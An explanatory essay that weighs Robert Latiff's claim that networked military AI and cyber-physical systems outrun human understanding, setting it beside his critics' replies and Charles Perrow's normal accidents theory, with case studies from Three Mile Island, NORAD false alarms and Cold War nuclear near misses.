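# Can highly integrated AI and cyber-physical systems become too complex for people to analyse?

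## Latiff's claim and what it would mean to analyse a system

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment, such as a power grid, a car or a missile defence battery. Owners increasingly connect these systems to one another and use artificial intelligence (AI) to help run them. Since the 1980s, sociologists and engineers have disagreed about whether people can foresee how such combinations will behave, or stop a failure once it has begun to spread. Robert H. Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general, is pessimistic about military systems. He argues that armed forces are building networks of fast, automated weapons and command systems that nobody fully understands, and that a mistake in one of them could set off fighting that no government chose.

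Latiff spent much of his career working with systems of this kind. According to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Major General Robert H. Latiff*, he took a doctorate in materials science, entered the Army in 1974 and moved to the Air Force in 1980. Latiff (2022), in *Book excerpt*, recalls commanding an Army depot in Europe in the mid-1970s that stored many hundreds of tactical nuclear weapons, which he would have had to release on an authenticated order. In the 1990s he worked on the upgrade of the Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado, for a time as director of test operations. From June 1999 to September 2000 he commanded the complex's operations centre, which assessed warnings of attack for the joint US and Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command. From 2002 he held posts at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, finally as its chief architect,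 responsible for making its systems work with one another and with civil and commercial ones. He retired in 2006.

Latiff has written two books on the subject. *Future War* (2017), which deals mainly with how countries fight, grew out of an undergraduate course on the ethics of new weapons that he has taught at the University of Notre Dame since 2010. *Future Peace* (2022) is about how countries come to fight. It concentrates on AI in command-and-control systems and in decision-support systems, which are software that gathers and interprets data to advise a human decision-maker. In a 2019 talk reported by the discussion forum The Common Good, Latiff named command and control as the most worrying use of AI. He told his publisher, in Notre Dame Press' *An Interview with Robert H. Latiff, Author of Future Peace* (2022), that he had set out to write about AI in decisions about war but found himself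 writing about technology in general. His critics object to the book's breadth.

### Complicated and complex systems

Anti-lock brakes are an everyday example of a cyber-physical system. Sensors measure the speed of each wheel, and software releases and reapplies the brake when a wheel is about to lock.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that none of its parts shows alone. For example, a traffic jam can form on an open motorway when one driver brakes lightly and each driver behind brakes a little harder, until cars half a mile back are standing still, although no car is defective and no driver meant to stop. Yasseri (2017) applies this idea to machines in *Never mind killer robots*, arguing that the joint behaviour of many machines can be much harder to predict than the sum of their individual actions.

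A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. Suppose a kettle trips a circuit breaker, which cuts power to the internet router, and an electronic front door lock that relies on the router stops responding. Someone at the door can see that the lock isn't working but cannot tell from the lock that the kettle was the cause.

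A system is tightly coupled when one event quickly forces the next, with little slack, delay or substitution possible. A traveller with half an hour between flights has a tightly coupled itinerary, and a late first flight ruins the rest of the trip. With five hours between flights, the same delay would only shorten the wait. Both terms come from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of accidents rests on them.

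A complex system in this sense differs from a complicated one, such as a mechanical watch. A watch has many parts, but each moves the next in a fixed and known way, so a watchmaker who knows the parts can predict what the watch will do. In a complex system, the effect of one part depends on what the others are doing, and effects feed back on their causes, so knowing the parts is not enough to predict what the whole system will do. City traffic is complex, although a car's controls are simple. The distinction is not sharp. A study of future command and control published by the UK government sorts systems into simple, complicated, complex and complex adaptive, but according to the study, researchers have not agreed on a definition of complexity.

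Software tends to push a system across that line. *How to Deal with the Complexity of Future Cyber-Physical Systems?*, a review of the engineering problem, notes that software creates very large state spaces, which make a system harder to understand, maintain or predict. A state space is the set of all conditions a system can be in. A program with *n* independent on-off settings has 2ⁿ states. Forty settings give about 1.1 trillion states, and a tester who checked a million a second would finish in under two weeks. With sixty settings, the same tester would need more than 36,000 years. Joining two systems multiplies their numbers of possible states, so two programs with forty settings each have 2⁸⁰ possible joint states.

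However, size alone does not make a system impossible to analyse. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, far too many to try, but engineers can prove that it adds correctly because the same rule applies to every digit. Systems are hard to analyse when they have a vast number of states and no such regularity.

### Four meanings of "analyse"

The claim that a system is "too complex to analyse" is ambiguous because "analyse" can refer to four different tasks. The table describes each one for a car with automatic emergency braking.

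| Task | When people do it | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Before use | What will the system do in conditions it has not yet met? | Engineers say how the car will react to a plastic bag blowing across a wet road |
| Verify | Before use, and after each change | Does the system meet its written specification? | Engineers check that the software always commands full braking within a set time of detecting an obstacle |
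| Diagnose | While a fault unfolds | What is going wrong now? | The car brakes on an empty road, and the driver has a second or two to work out why |
| Explain | Afterwards | What happened, and why? | Investigators reconstruct the event from recorded data |

People can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Braking software that passes every check against its specification will still stop hard for a plastic bag if the specification requires it to brake for anything the sensors classify as an obstacle. Investigators regularly explain accidents that nobody predicted, given months and good records. Diagnosis has to be finished before the fault does its damage, so a fault that an engineer could trace in an afternoon is undiagnosable in practice if it does that damage in four seconds. Prediction can also be partial. An engineer who cannot say exactly what a system will do next may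 still be able to show that it will stay within certain limits, which is often enough for safety.

Writers on military AI are mostly concerned with prediction. The National Intelligence University (2023), a US government college for intelligence officers, says that advanced AI systems are inherently difficult to predict because they are complex. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly says that no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command enterprise during a real crisis, so planners must rely on exercises and wargames, which are also insufficient. Neither statement implies that people could not verify part of the system or explain a failure afterwards.

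Latiff does not separate the four. He worries that "we do not completely understand the systems", and explains this as how they are built, how they operate and how they fail, which involves all four. Most of his examples, though, concern prediction and diagnosis. In them, commanders did not see an event coming and have no time to work out what it is.

### The argument

Latiff's argument can be set out as the following premises. Their content comes from his texts, but the numbering and order are a reconstruction.

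1. Armed forces are joining many separate systems into networks.
2. Automation makes these networks act very fast.
3. Nobody fully understands how the joined systems interact.
4. An error in one part can spread through the network.
5. Leaders under time pressure act on systems and information that they do not understand.

If the premises hold, an error or a misread event could start or widen a war without anyone deciding to.

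The strongest evidence is for the joining of systems, because the people doing it have described it themselves. Latiff's first chapter takes its title, "A Giant Armed Nervous System", from Patrick Tucker's 2017 Defense One article, *The Future the US Military is Constructing*. Tucker reported that the heads of the US armed services were converging on a plan to connect every aircraft, ship, vehicle and soldier's handset. "I want to network everything to everything," said Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy. General David Goldfein of the Air Force took Tesla as his model, saying that when one car hits a pothole, every self-driving Tesla behind it avoids the hole. In an earlier demonstration, a Marine Corps F-35B fighter had located a drone and passed targeting data to a destroyer, which shot the drone down. Tucker added that the effort to understand how well these parts would work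 together had only just begun.

Richardson also said that linking platforms makes the rate of progress "factorial". The term also fits the difficulty of analysing the linked systems. Ten systems have 45 possible pairings, but they can act one after another in 3,628,800 different orders, and in a complex system the order can matter. In Goldfein's pothole example, a channel that instantly shares a correct warning with every vehicle would share a false one just as quickly.

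Latiff's examples of speed in *Hitting the Books* (2022), an extract from *Future Peace* on Engadget, are hypersonic missiles, which leave their targets very little time to decide, and swarms of autonomous weapons. He contrasts them with the experience of Hal Moore, a US officer who described stepping back now and then from the fighting in Vietnam's Ia Drang valley in 1965 to think about what was happening and what was not. Latiff doubts that a battle at machine speed would allow this.

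Latiff's argument depends most on the premise that nobody fully understands the interactions, which is also the premise with the least direct support. He states it firmly in a line from the book quoted by Notre Dame News, that today's weapons "are too complex to understand even by those who employ them". Elsewhere he is more careful. He attributes to "some military scholars" the fear of unexpected interactions between networks, and to "current writers" on the dangers of AI the view that it is by nature neither understandable nor predictable. His most concrete evidence is a 2018 study by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, which found serious vulnerabilities in weapon systems. Its testers were able to take control of systems largely undetected. The study shows that the weapons' owners did not know about these weaknesses, but not that they could not have known,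 since the testers found them.

Latiff mostly claims that people do not understand these systems, which is weaker than claiming that they cannot. He comes closest to the stronger claim in *Technology as a Challenge to Peace* (Latiff, 2022), an essay replying to his critics. There he writes that once immensely complex software is everywhere, it will be "challenging or impossible" to correct its errors, and that attacks in cyberspace can have a complexity "that no human brain can follow". But he also calls for intensive testing of AI weapons in the same essay, which would waste money if analysis were hopeless. It is more consistent to read him as saying that armed forces are fielding these systems faster than anyone is studying them.

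Latiff describes two ways an error might spread. In the first, the error stays inside the network. He writes that a mistake by one autonomous weapon among many "could speed through the system with possibly catastrophic consequences", but doesn't give a mechanism. In the second, the error passes through people in two countries. A computer intrusion meant to gather intelligence accidentally disables part of an electric grid, and the victim mistakes this for an attack and responds out of all proportion. The second case is easier to believe, since it needs only one unplanned technical effect and one wrong guess about intent.

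He also cites the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster as proof that systems can cascade out of control when their operators understand them poorly. But the causes he lists are a flawed design and badly trained staff, and people can correct both. Those who trust in good engineering or well-run organisations could therefore cite Chernobyl just as readily.

Latiff draws on Richard Danzig to explain the pressure on leaders. Danzig is a former US Navy secretary and the author of *Technology Roulette* (2018), a think-tank report on how militaries that compete for technological superiority may lose control of what they build. His example is the start of the First World War. The armies of 1914 had railways, telegraphs, machine guns, quick-firing artillery and a bureaucracy for mass mobilisation, and nobody had used all of these together on such a scale. They made it possible to deploy huge forces quickly,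 which put pressure on each government to strike before its enemy was ready. Latiff thinks that computer networks and satellites create the same pressure today, because they are fragile and favour whoever strikes first. The parallel supports his point about time better than his point about ignorance, because the general staffs of 1914 knew their railway timetables in detail, even though they had never seen the whole combination at work.

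Danzig thinks AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons were, and Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) gives some reasons from an interview with him. A nuclear weapon cannot copy itself or change the code that controls it. Commanders also use computers, unlike nuclear weapons, to decide whether to use weapons, including computers themselves. If the software advising them is wrong, they would be relying on that same software to detect the error.

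The other influence is the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's book *The Logic of Failure*. Latiff draws on its account of how people mishandle systems with many interrelated parts. They fix on one element, overgeneralise from it, overcorrect, and overlook the side effects of their actions. They also extrapolate from the moment, so whatever angers or worries them now dominates their forecasts. Dörner's account locates part of the trouble in the people. Even if a network could be analysed in principle, a frightened official who looks at only one part of it could still fail to understand it.

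### The nervous system and the unstable equilibrium

The argument combines two meanings of "nervous". Tucker used "giant, armed nervous system" to describe wiring, with sensors and weapons everywhere and signals running between them. Latiff writes that a person under constant anxiety becomes jumpy and sometimes aggressive, and that armed forces surrounded by threats and ambiguous signals may become "nervous" in the same way. This is plausible for soldiers and commanders, but it is only a figure of speech for machines, since a network has no anxiety. The nearest mechanical equivalent would be a low threshold, at which weak or doubtful signals are enough to trigger a response. Engineers choose thresholds and can change them. Latiff leaves open whether fast communication makes a knee-jerk reaction more or less likely.

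In the second image, Latiff writes that global connections, aggressive behaviour and automated decisions together create "a sort of unstable equilibrium in which an unexpected event could precipitate a failure". In mechanics, a ball at the bottom of a bowl is in stable equilibrium because it rolls back after a nudge, while a ball balanced on top of a hill is in unstable equilibrium. After a nudge, the second ball's distance from the top at first grows exponentially, by the same factor in each unit of time. If the growth rate doubles, anyone trying to catch the ball has half as long to do it. In its simplest form, the worry about automation is that it similarly shortens the time people have to stop a failure.

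Taken literally, the image of a ball on a hilltop is too strong. Small shocks such as computer intrusions and close passes between satellites happen often, and they have not led to a war between major powers. A ball in a shallow bowl fits the record better, since it would settle back after most nudges but not after a large one. Latiff's claim would then be that technology is making the bowl shallower. One could in principle test this by counting near misses and seeing how far each of them went, but he does not attempt it.

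### The critics and Latiff's replies

The philosophy journal *Existenz* published a symposium on *Future Peace*, with essays by Gregory Reichberg, George Lucas, Patrick Bratton and Ryan Jenkins and a reply by Latiff. The issue is dated Spring 2022 but came out in February 2024, so its contributors can discuss the war in Gaza that began in October 2023.

Reichberg (2022), in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Latiff treats all military AI alike. His counter-example is Aegis, the combat system that US warships use against missiles and aircraft. Aegis relies mainly on knowledge-based software, an early form of AI in which programmers write down expert rules. Reichberg says that engineers understand this method very well, and that the Navy has tested the system rigorously and refined crew training over the years, so that the benefits outweigh the known risks.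 Most of Latiff's reservations seem to him to apply only to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. He notes that even the designers of a neural network may be unable to trace how it reached its output, before or after deployment. This makes two of the four tasks, prediction and explanation, harder.

Latiff concedes the point, replying that "not all artificial intelligence systems are equally worrisome." He distinguishes expert systems built on orderly data from machine-learning systems trained on vast, possibly biased and sometimes sparse data. He is less worried about AI in a predictable field such as logistics. He also rejects a ban on AI in weapons as neither feasible nor advisable, and says that whether the risks outweigh the benefits depends on the application.

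The concession narrows his claim but does not defeat it. Reichberg defends Aegis as a single system with a long record of its own. In the demonstration that Tucker described, an Aegis destroyer fired using data from an F-35B. Years of testing Aegis by itself are little guide to what it will do with data from an aircraft that the designers of Aegis did not have in mind. If the danger lies in the interactions between parts, understanding each part well does not rule it out, although it surely makes analysis easier.

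Reichberg also partly strengthens the case. He cites a Norwegian defence executive who says that fully testing an advanced military system can take more than eight years. States that fear falling behind will be tempted to cut testing short. If they did, competition would contribute as much as complexity to people's ignorance of how a weapon behaves.

Lucas (2024), in *From Future War to Future Peace*, disputes a different claim, that new technology makes war more frequent. He calls this "conjecture, speculation, and barely a plausible induction from the evidence". He argues that wars have political and economic causes, and that technology changes how destructive they are, not how often they happen. The telescope helped the Venetian navy win battles but did not cause more of them. Nobody can name a war that countries fought because they had drones or precision-guided bombs, and nuclear weapons,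 if anything, probably prevented a war. Reichberg has doubts here too, finding Latiff's reasoning intuitively plausible but asking for evidence. He also quotes the analyst Nathan Leys on the opposite possibility: "if there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb", so a leader who wants to calm a crisis could treat an incident involving an autonomous weapon as a malfunction.

Latiff concedes a good deal in his reply. He is not sure that he ever said technology causes more wars, and if he did, he "sent the wrong message". He argues that an unquestioning belief in new weapons contributes to leaders' decisions to fight, and he agrees that this is hard to prove. He suggests that Vladimir Putin's boasts about new missiles before the invasion of Ukraine may be an example. The book goes a little further than he remembers. In the passage that Notre Dame News quotes, he writes that the new technologies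 "may actually increase the chances of war".

Lucas does, however, agree with Latiff about accidents. He accepts the "unstable equilibrium" as "a clear and present danger", says that new technology increasingly creates a risk of accidents and political misperceptions, and wants a rigorous regime for testing AI weapons throughout their service life. This is the part of Latiff's case that bears on whether people can analyse such systems, and it does not depend on any view about why leaders choose war. Lucas's agreement lends it some support because he is the harshest of the critics, but both men are relying on judgement. Lucas offers no more data for the accident risk than Latiff does, and the objection that a counterfactual is hard to prove applies here too.

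The dispute extends beyond one journal. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, introduce a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, and a sceptical essay from June 2026 is titled *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Latiff would be unlikely to dispute that title, since in his argument people are the ones who act, relying on systems they do not understand.

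Bratton (2022), in *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace*, starts from the usual view of escalation. As a 2008 study by the think tank RAND put it, "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons." Bratton thinks Latiff makes an important addition to this view, that automation could take the choice away from people, either because a weapon acts without them or because they must decide too quickly on too much information. Bratton, who teaches at the US Army War College, is less convinced that leaders will be tempted by easy wars. In twenty years of teaching officers, he has rarely heard one predict that the next war would be easy. He also complains that Latiff lists many causes of war without saying how they are linked or which matter most.

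Bratton says that *Future Peace* makes an excellent case for what scholars call normal accidents theory, but his main regret is that Latiff did not engage with the theory itself, which would have strengthened the book. He means Perrow's work and *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in which the political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons. In his reply, Latiff agrees that Sagan's work is very pertinent and says that he did not know this part of it when he wrote the book. But he takes that work to be about the danger of spreading more weapons to more countries. He does not mention interactive complexity or tight coupling, although Bratton had quoted Sagan on what happens when a system has both.

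## The case that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems

Charles Perrow, whose theory Bratton wanted Latiff to use, studied organisations. After a reactor partly melted down in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, he wrote a paper on the organisational side of the accident for the presidential commission that investigated it. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1984) then set out to supply the coherent theory of accidents that he had not found in engineering or social science. He argues that in certain systems serious accidents result from the way the parts fit together, and that better parts and training make these accidents rarer but cannot rule them out.

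### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the core under high pressure and picked up heat. The steam generators transferred that heat to water in the secondary loop, which boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, part water and part steam, cushioned changes in pressure in the primary loop. A relief valve at the top of the tank let steam out if the pressure rose too high.

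At 4 a.m. on 28 March the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped. According to *Book Review*, an Ohio University course text on Perrow's book, the probable cause was a false control signal, after perhaps a cupful of water had leaked through a seal. Emergency pumps started within seconds, as designed. But a closed valve blocked each of the two backup lines, most likely because workers had shut the valves for a test two days earlier and not reopened them. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights that showed the valves were closed. A maintenance tag hid one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The crew found the closed valves after eight minutes.

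Because the secondary loop was no longer carrying heat away, pressure rose in the primary loop and the relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing about 6 per cent of the earlier heat. Five seconds later, the pressure had fallen far enough that the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

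Nobody in the control room knew this. A panel light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, but the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut.

Two minutes into the accident, high-pressure pumps automatically began pouring about 1,000 gallons of emergency cooling water a minute into the primary loop. The crew saw the water level in the pressuriser climbing. They had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a pressure shock could break pipes. They turned one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. They had no gauge for the water level over the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the designers had seen no need for one because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The crew assumed that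 if the pressuriser had plenty of water, the core did too.

The water in the core soon began to boil, and the steam pushed water out of the core and up into the pressuriser. The water level there, which reassured the crew, was rising partly because the core was losing water. Over the first 100 minutes the system lost 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its coolant. Coolant escaped through the open valve for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a second valve behind it. By then the top of the core was dry, and more than half of the core eventually melted. People living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem of radiation, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the NRC reports no detectable effect on anyone's health.

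| Failure | Taken alone | In combination |
|---|---|---|
| Main feedwater pumps stop | Backup pumps take over and the plant shuts down normally | Heat and pressure build up in the primary loop |
| Valves on the backup lines are closed | The crew opens them after eight minutes | The heat builds up faster and the crew has a second problem to puzzle over |
| Relief valve sticks open | The crew closes the second valve behind it | Coolant drains away for over two hours |
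| Panel light shows the command, not the valve | Harmless as long as the valve obeys | The crew does not know there is a leak |

Perrow counts these four failures in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), his later encyclopedia summary of the theory. Three of them had happened before, and he says the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, instead lists six human, design and mechanical failures. The presidential commission concluded that one of the four, the closed valves, had no significant effect on the outcome, apart from adding to the confusion.

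### Why the crew did not understand it in time

At Three Mile Island, more than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, describes operators turning alarms off because so many were sounding that none was informative. The computer that printed out readings fell an hour and a half behind. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, which should have revealed the leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and the crew was used to a hot pipe. The crew had never seen low pressure in the reactor together with a high level in the pressuriser, either in the plant or in training.

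The industry trained operators for accidents that the designers had anticipated, which generally meant one main failure at a time. Perrow thinks it had good reason to, because the number of possible combinations of failures is nearly limitless. A plant like this one had between one and two thousand valves. If each of just 1,000 valves might be in the wrong position, there are 499,500 possible pairs of errors and about 166 million sets of three, far more than any crew could rehearse.

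Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, blamed the operators, and the presidential commission largely did too. Perrow disagreed, and the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him as writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." He calls their decision to cut the water flow a "retrospective error", one that became an error only when investigators knew the outcome. They had to decide before anyone could tell what kind of leak they had, and some of the manufacturer's own experts shared their fear of filling the pressuriser. After the accident the company told operators to keep the water on, but this proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the rule went back to something close to the old one.

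Somebody had predicted the accident at Three Mile Island, which is awkward for Perrow. In 1977 Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote a memo describing how a leak could raise the level in the pressuriser while the core lost water, and how operators would then cut the emergency flow. That September, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut the flow in this way after the same kind of valve stuck open. The reactor escaped damage because it was running at 9 per cent of full power and the operators soon found the valve. An engineer whom Babcock & Wilcox sent to investigate wrote a memo urging the company to warn its other customers, but the company had still not decided whether to do so when Three Mile Island melted down.

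Perrow tells this story himself and replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities sent the NRC some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody had a workable method of sorting them. This explains why the memos got lost, but it doesn't show that the accident was unforeseeable. Michelson, an engineer with time to think, had predicted the sequence of events that the crew could not diagnose in the minutes they had. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that people can be unable to diagnose a failure in a complex system as it happens, but much weaker evidence that they cannot predict one.

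### The signs of complexity and of tight coupling

Perrow distinguishes component failure accidents from normal accidents, which he also calls system accidents. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an expected path. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, the operator knows what will happen next, even if he can't prevent it. In a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated and that, for some critical period, nobody on the spot can understand.

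He identifies interactive complexity by eight features of a system:

- **Proximity.** Parts with unrelated jobs sit close together, so that trouble in one can reach another.
- **Common-mode connections.** One part serves several others, and its failure disrupts all of them.
- **Interconnected subsystems.** A chemical plant, for example, uses waste heat from one stage to warm another.
- **Limited substitution.** Specialised staff and exacting materials cannot easily stand in for one another.
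- **Feedback loops**, especially unfamiliar or unintended ones.
- **Multiple, interacting controls.** Changing one setting alters the effect of others.
- **Indirect information.** Operators infer what they cannot measure, as the crew inferred the water level over the core.
- **Limited understanding.** Engineers know that a process works without fully knowing why.

Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, which follow the planned order of work or are at least plainly visible. The 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* uses the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* to show how proximity can cause a complex interaction. The ship's designers had not intended its oil tank and engine room to interact. The tanker scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where the oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the warm pump room, thinned, ran along a shaft into the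 engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil.

Complexity is a matter of degree. Most interactions in any system are linear, and the *Book Review* suggests that the systems most prone to normal accidents might have 90 per cent linear interactions where others have 99. On these illustrative figures, the proportion of interactions that could produce a surprise is ten times higher in the accident-prone systems. Complexity is also different from sophistication: Perrow regards making fighter aircraft as difficult but linear, and a university as complex.

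Tight coupling has six signs. The process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and only one method will reach the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them, and so do substitutes, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can improvise all three. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes. In two designs by other manufacturers, according to Perrow, this would have taken 15 and 30 minutes, so the same leak would have left operators more time to think.

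To rate a system in this way, an analyst first has to decide where it ends. *Normal Accidents*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, describes one of Perrow's cases, Lake Peigneur in Louisiana. Texaco was drilling for oil in the shallow lake, and the Diamond Crystal Company was mining salt underneath it. In November 1980 the drill broke into the mine, and the lake drained into it within hours. Both operations were ordinary, but the danger came from a connection between them that neither company had treated as part of its own system.

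### The chart

Perrow plots systems on a chart with two axes. Interactions run from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling runs from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. Four of his examples illustrate the corners.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

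Perrow expects normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, where failures can combine in ways that nobody recognises and spread before anyone works out what they are. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it gives way, engineers understand what is happening but usually cannot stop it. A university is complex and often produces surprises, as when a lecturer leaves and three courses lose their teacher, but it is loosely coupled, so a dean has time to find a substitute, move a class or reverse a decision. A post office is simple and loosely coupled, so it is easy to understand and can let the mail wait.

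He put aircraft, chemical plants, space missions and military early-warning systems in the same corner. He classed power grids as linear but tightly coupled, and "military adventures" as complex but loosely coupled. He made these placements by judgement, without a scale, and critics have asked whether anyone could test a theory that depends on them. He also accepted that a system's place can change. Air traffic controllers made their system more linear and less tightly coupled when they gave aircraft fixed corridors and minimum distances. He says many technologies started in the complex, tightly coupled corner and left it as people gained experience.

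### Who should be in control

Complexity and tight coupling require opposite ways of running an organisation. Complex systems need local discretion, because the people closest to an unexpected combination of small failures are the most likely to understand it. Tight coupling requires central command and instant obedience, since one event quickly forces the next, nobody has time to confer, and only those at the top of the organisation can see the whole. The manager of a dam can centralise, a university can leave decisions to its departments, and a post office can work either way. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs local discretion and central command at the same time.

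Operators who follow a rule without hesitation will respond quickly to the emergency it was written for. At Three Mile Island on 28 March, however, the rule about the pressuriser was the wrong one, and the crew needed the freedom to disregard it. Crews who feel free to disregard rules will sometimes do so when the rule is right. Perrow reports in *Normal Accidents* that he and his colleagues saw the need for both strict obedience and discretion, and "could not find a way to have both". Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some crews do switch between the two. Perrow himself saw chemical plant operators override a central automatic system to isolate part of a plant by hand, and he suspected that most risky systems lean too far towards central control.

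A similar problem arises between organisations. The memos about the relief valve never reached Three Mile Island because the companies and agencies of the nuclear industry were only loosely coupled. Perrow doubts that tighter coupling would have helped, since every plant would then have received every other plant's alarms, and people would have been overwhelmed. The US service chiefs who want to network everything to everything would face the same overload.

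### How safety devices cause accidents

Perrow argues that the safeguards usually added after a failure also add complexity, and so can cause accidents of their own. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was one such safeguard. The company had installed it after an earlier failure of the relief valve in the same reactor, to help operators follow what the valve was doing. The valves on the backup lines had probably been left closed after a safety test.

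A safety device can do harm by breaking. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of zirconium sheet that a safety committee had insisted on adding came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow classes this as a component failure accident, but he notes that the part was not on the blueprints, so investigators at first did not know what they were looking for. A device can also act when it shouldn't. If each of four detectors gives one false alarm in a hundred years and any one of them can shut a plant down, the plant will have a false shutdown about once in 25 years. On one Ranger space probe, a short circuit in a testing circuit drained the power supply before the probe reached the Moon. Testing a safety device may also put a plant in an unusual state. According to the publisher of *Normal Accidents*, the test of a new safety system helped cause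 the Chernobyl meltdown.

False alarms at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in June 1980 show the same mechanism in a warning system. NORAD's computers continuously sent a message to other command posts to confirm that the line was working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip costing 46 cents began replacing the zero with other numbers, and bomber crews started their engines. Three days later it happened again. NORAD had no screen that showed what it was actually sending out, which Perrow compares to the valve light at Three Mile Island. Its officers decided within about three minutes that the second alarm was false, because neither the satellites nor the radars had detected a missile. The line check was a safeguard that caused the false alarm, but other safeguards exposed it because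 they did not depend on the faulty chip.

### Common-cause failure

Backups protect a system well only if they fail independently of one another. In a common-cause failure, a single event disables several parts that were meant to back each other up.

Suppose a system has two channels, either of which is enough to keep it safe, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is

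1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire, a flood or the same faulty software. The chance of losing both is then the chance of a shared failure plus the chance of two separate ones:

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051.

That is about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the original one in a million. Common causes account for 98 per cent of the risk. Adding a third channel exposed to the same causes would lower the total by less than 2 per cent, whereas with full independence it would have cut the risk a thousandfold. Making each channel ten times more reliable would cut the risk tenfold instead of a hundredfold. To bring the risk down to about two in a million, engineers would have to reduce the share of failures due to common causes from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per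 cent. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who complained that every proposed cure for common-cause failure added components, and so added to the complexity that had caused the trouble.

A shared cause of failure can also mislead the people who rely on the backups. According to a list of nuclear mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, all links between NORAD and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, went dead on the night of 24 November 1961, as did the links to the early-warning radars. The lines were supposed to follow separate routes, so to the officers on duty a coincidence looked almost impossible and an attack looked likely. They put bomber crews on alert. A bomber already in the air near Thule, a US base in Greenland with one of the radars, reported that the base was still there. All the lines ran through one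 relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The officers' reasoning would have been sound if the lines had been independent, but because they weren't, an equipment failure looked like evidence of an attack.

Earlier that year, a B-52 bomber had broken up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs on board. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), a declassified memo by Parker Jones of Sandia National Laboratories found that three of the four safety devices on one type of bomb had failed and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, had worked. If each device independently failed once in 1,000 accidents, three would fail together once in a billion. Their failure together in an early accident suggests that the break-up of the aircraft defeated several devices at once.

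### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared its predictions with those of the rival view, that well-run organisations can prevent such accidents, and searched the archives for accidents and near misses that would support one over the other. Nuclear weapons looked like the hardest case for Perrow, because the military had strict discipline, ample money and strong reasons to be careful, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. If Perrow was right, the records should still contain many close calls. Sagan devotes two chapters to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and one to an accident at Thule in 1968.

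One of the close calls began around midnight on 25 October 1962, at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota. The armed forces had been warned to expect Soviet saboteurs. A guard saw a bear climbing the fence, mistook it for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which automatically set off alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and the klaxon that sounded was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. The aircraft were already moving down the runway when an officer drove out and signalled them to stop.

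Each element was trivial on its own. Spreading an alarm from base to base is a sensible precaution, and a wiring error does no harm until someone uses the circuit. The ban on drills was a safety measure intended to prevent confusion, but because of it the pilots could not take the alarm for a drill, the one harmless explanation they might otherwise have considered.

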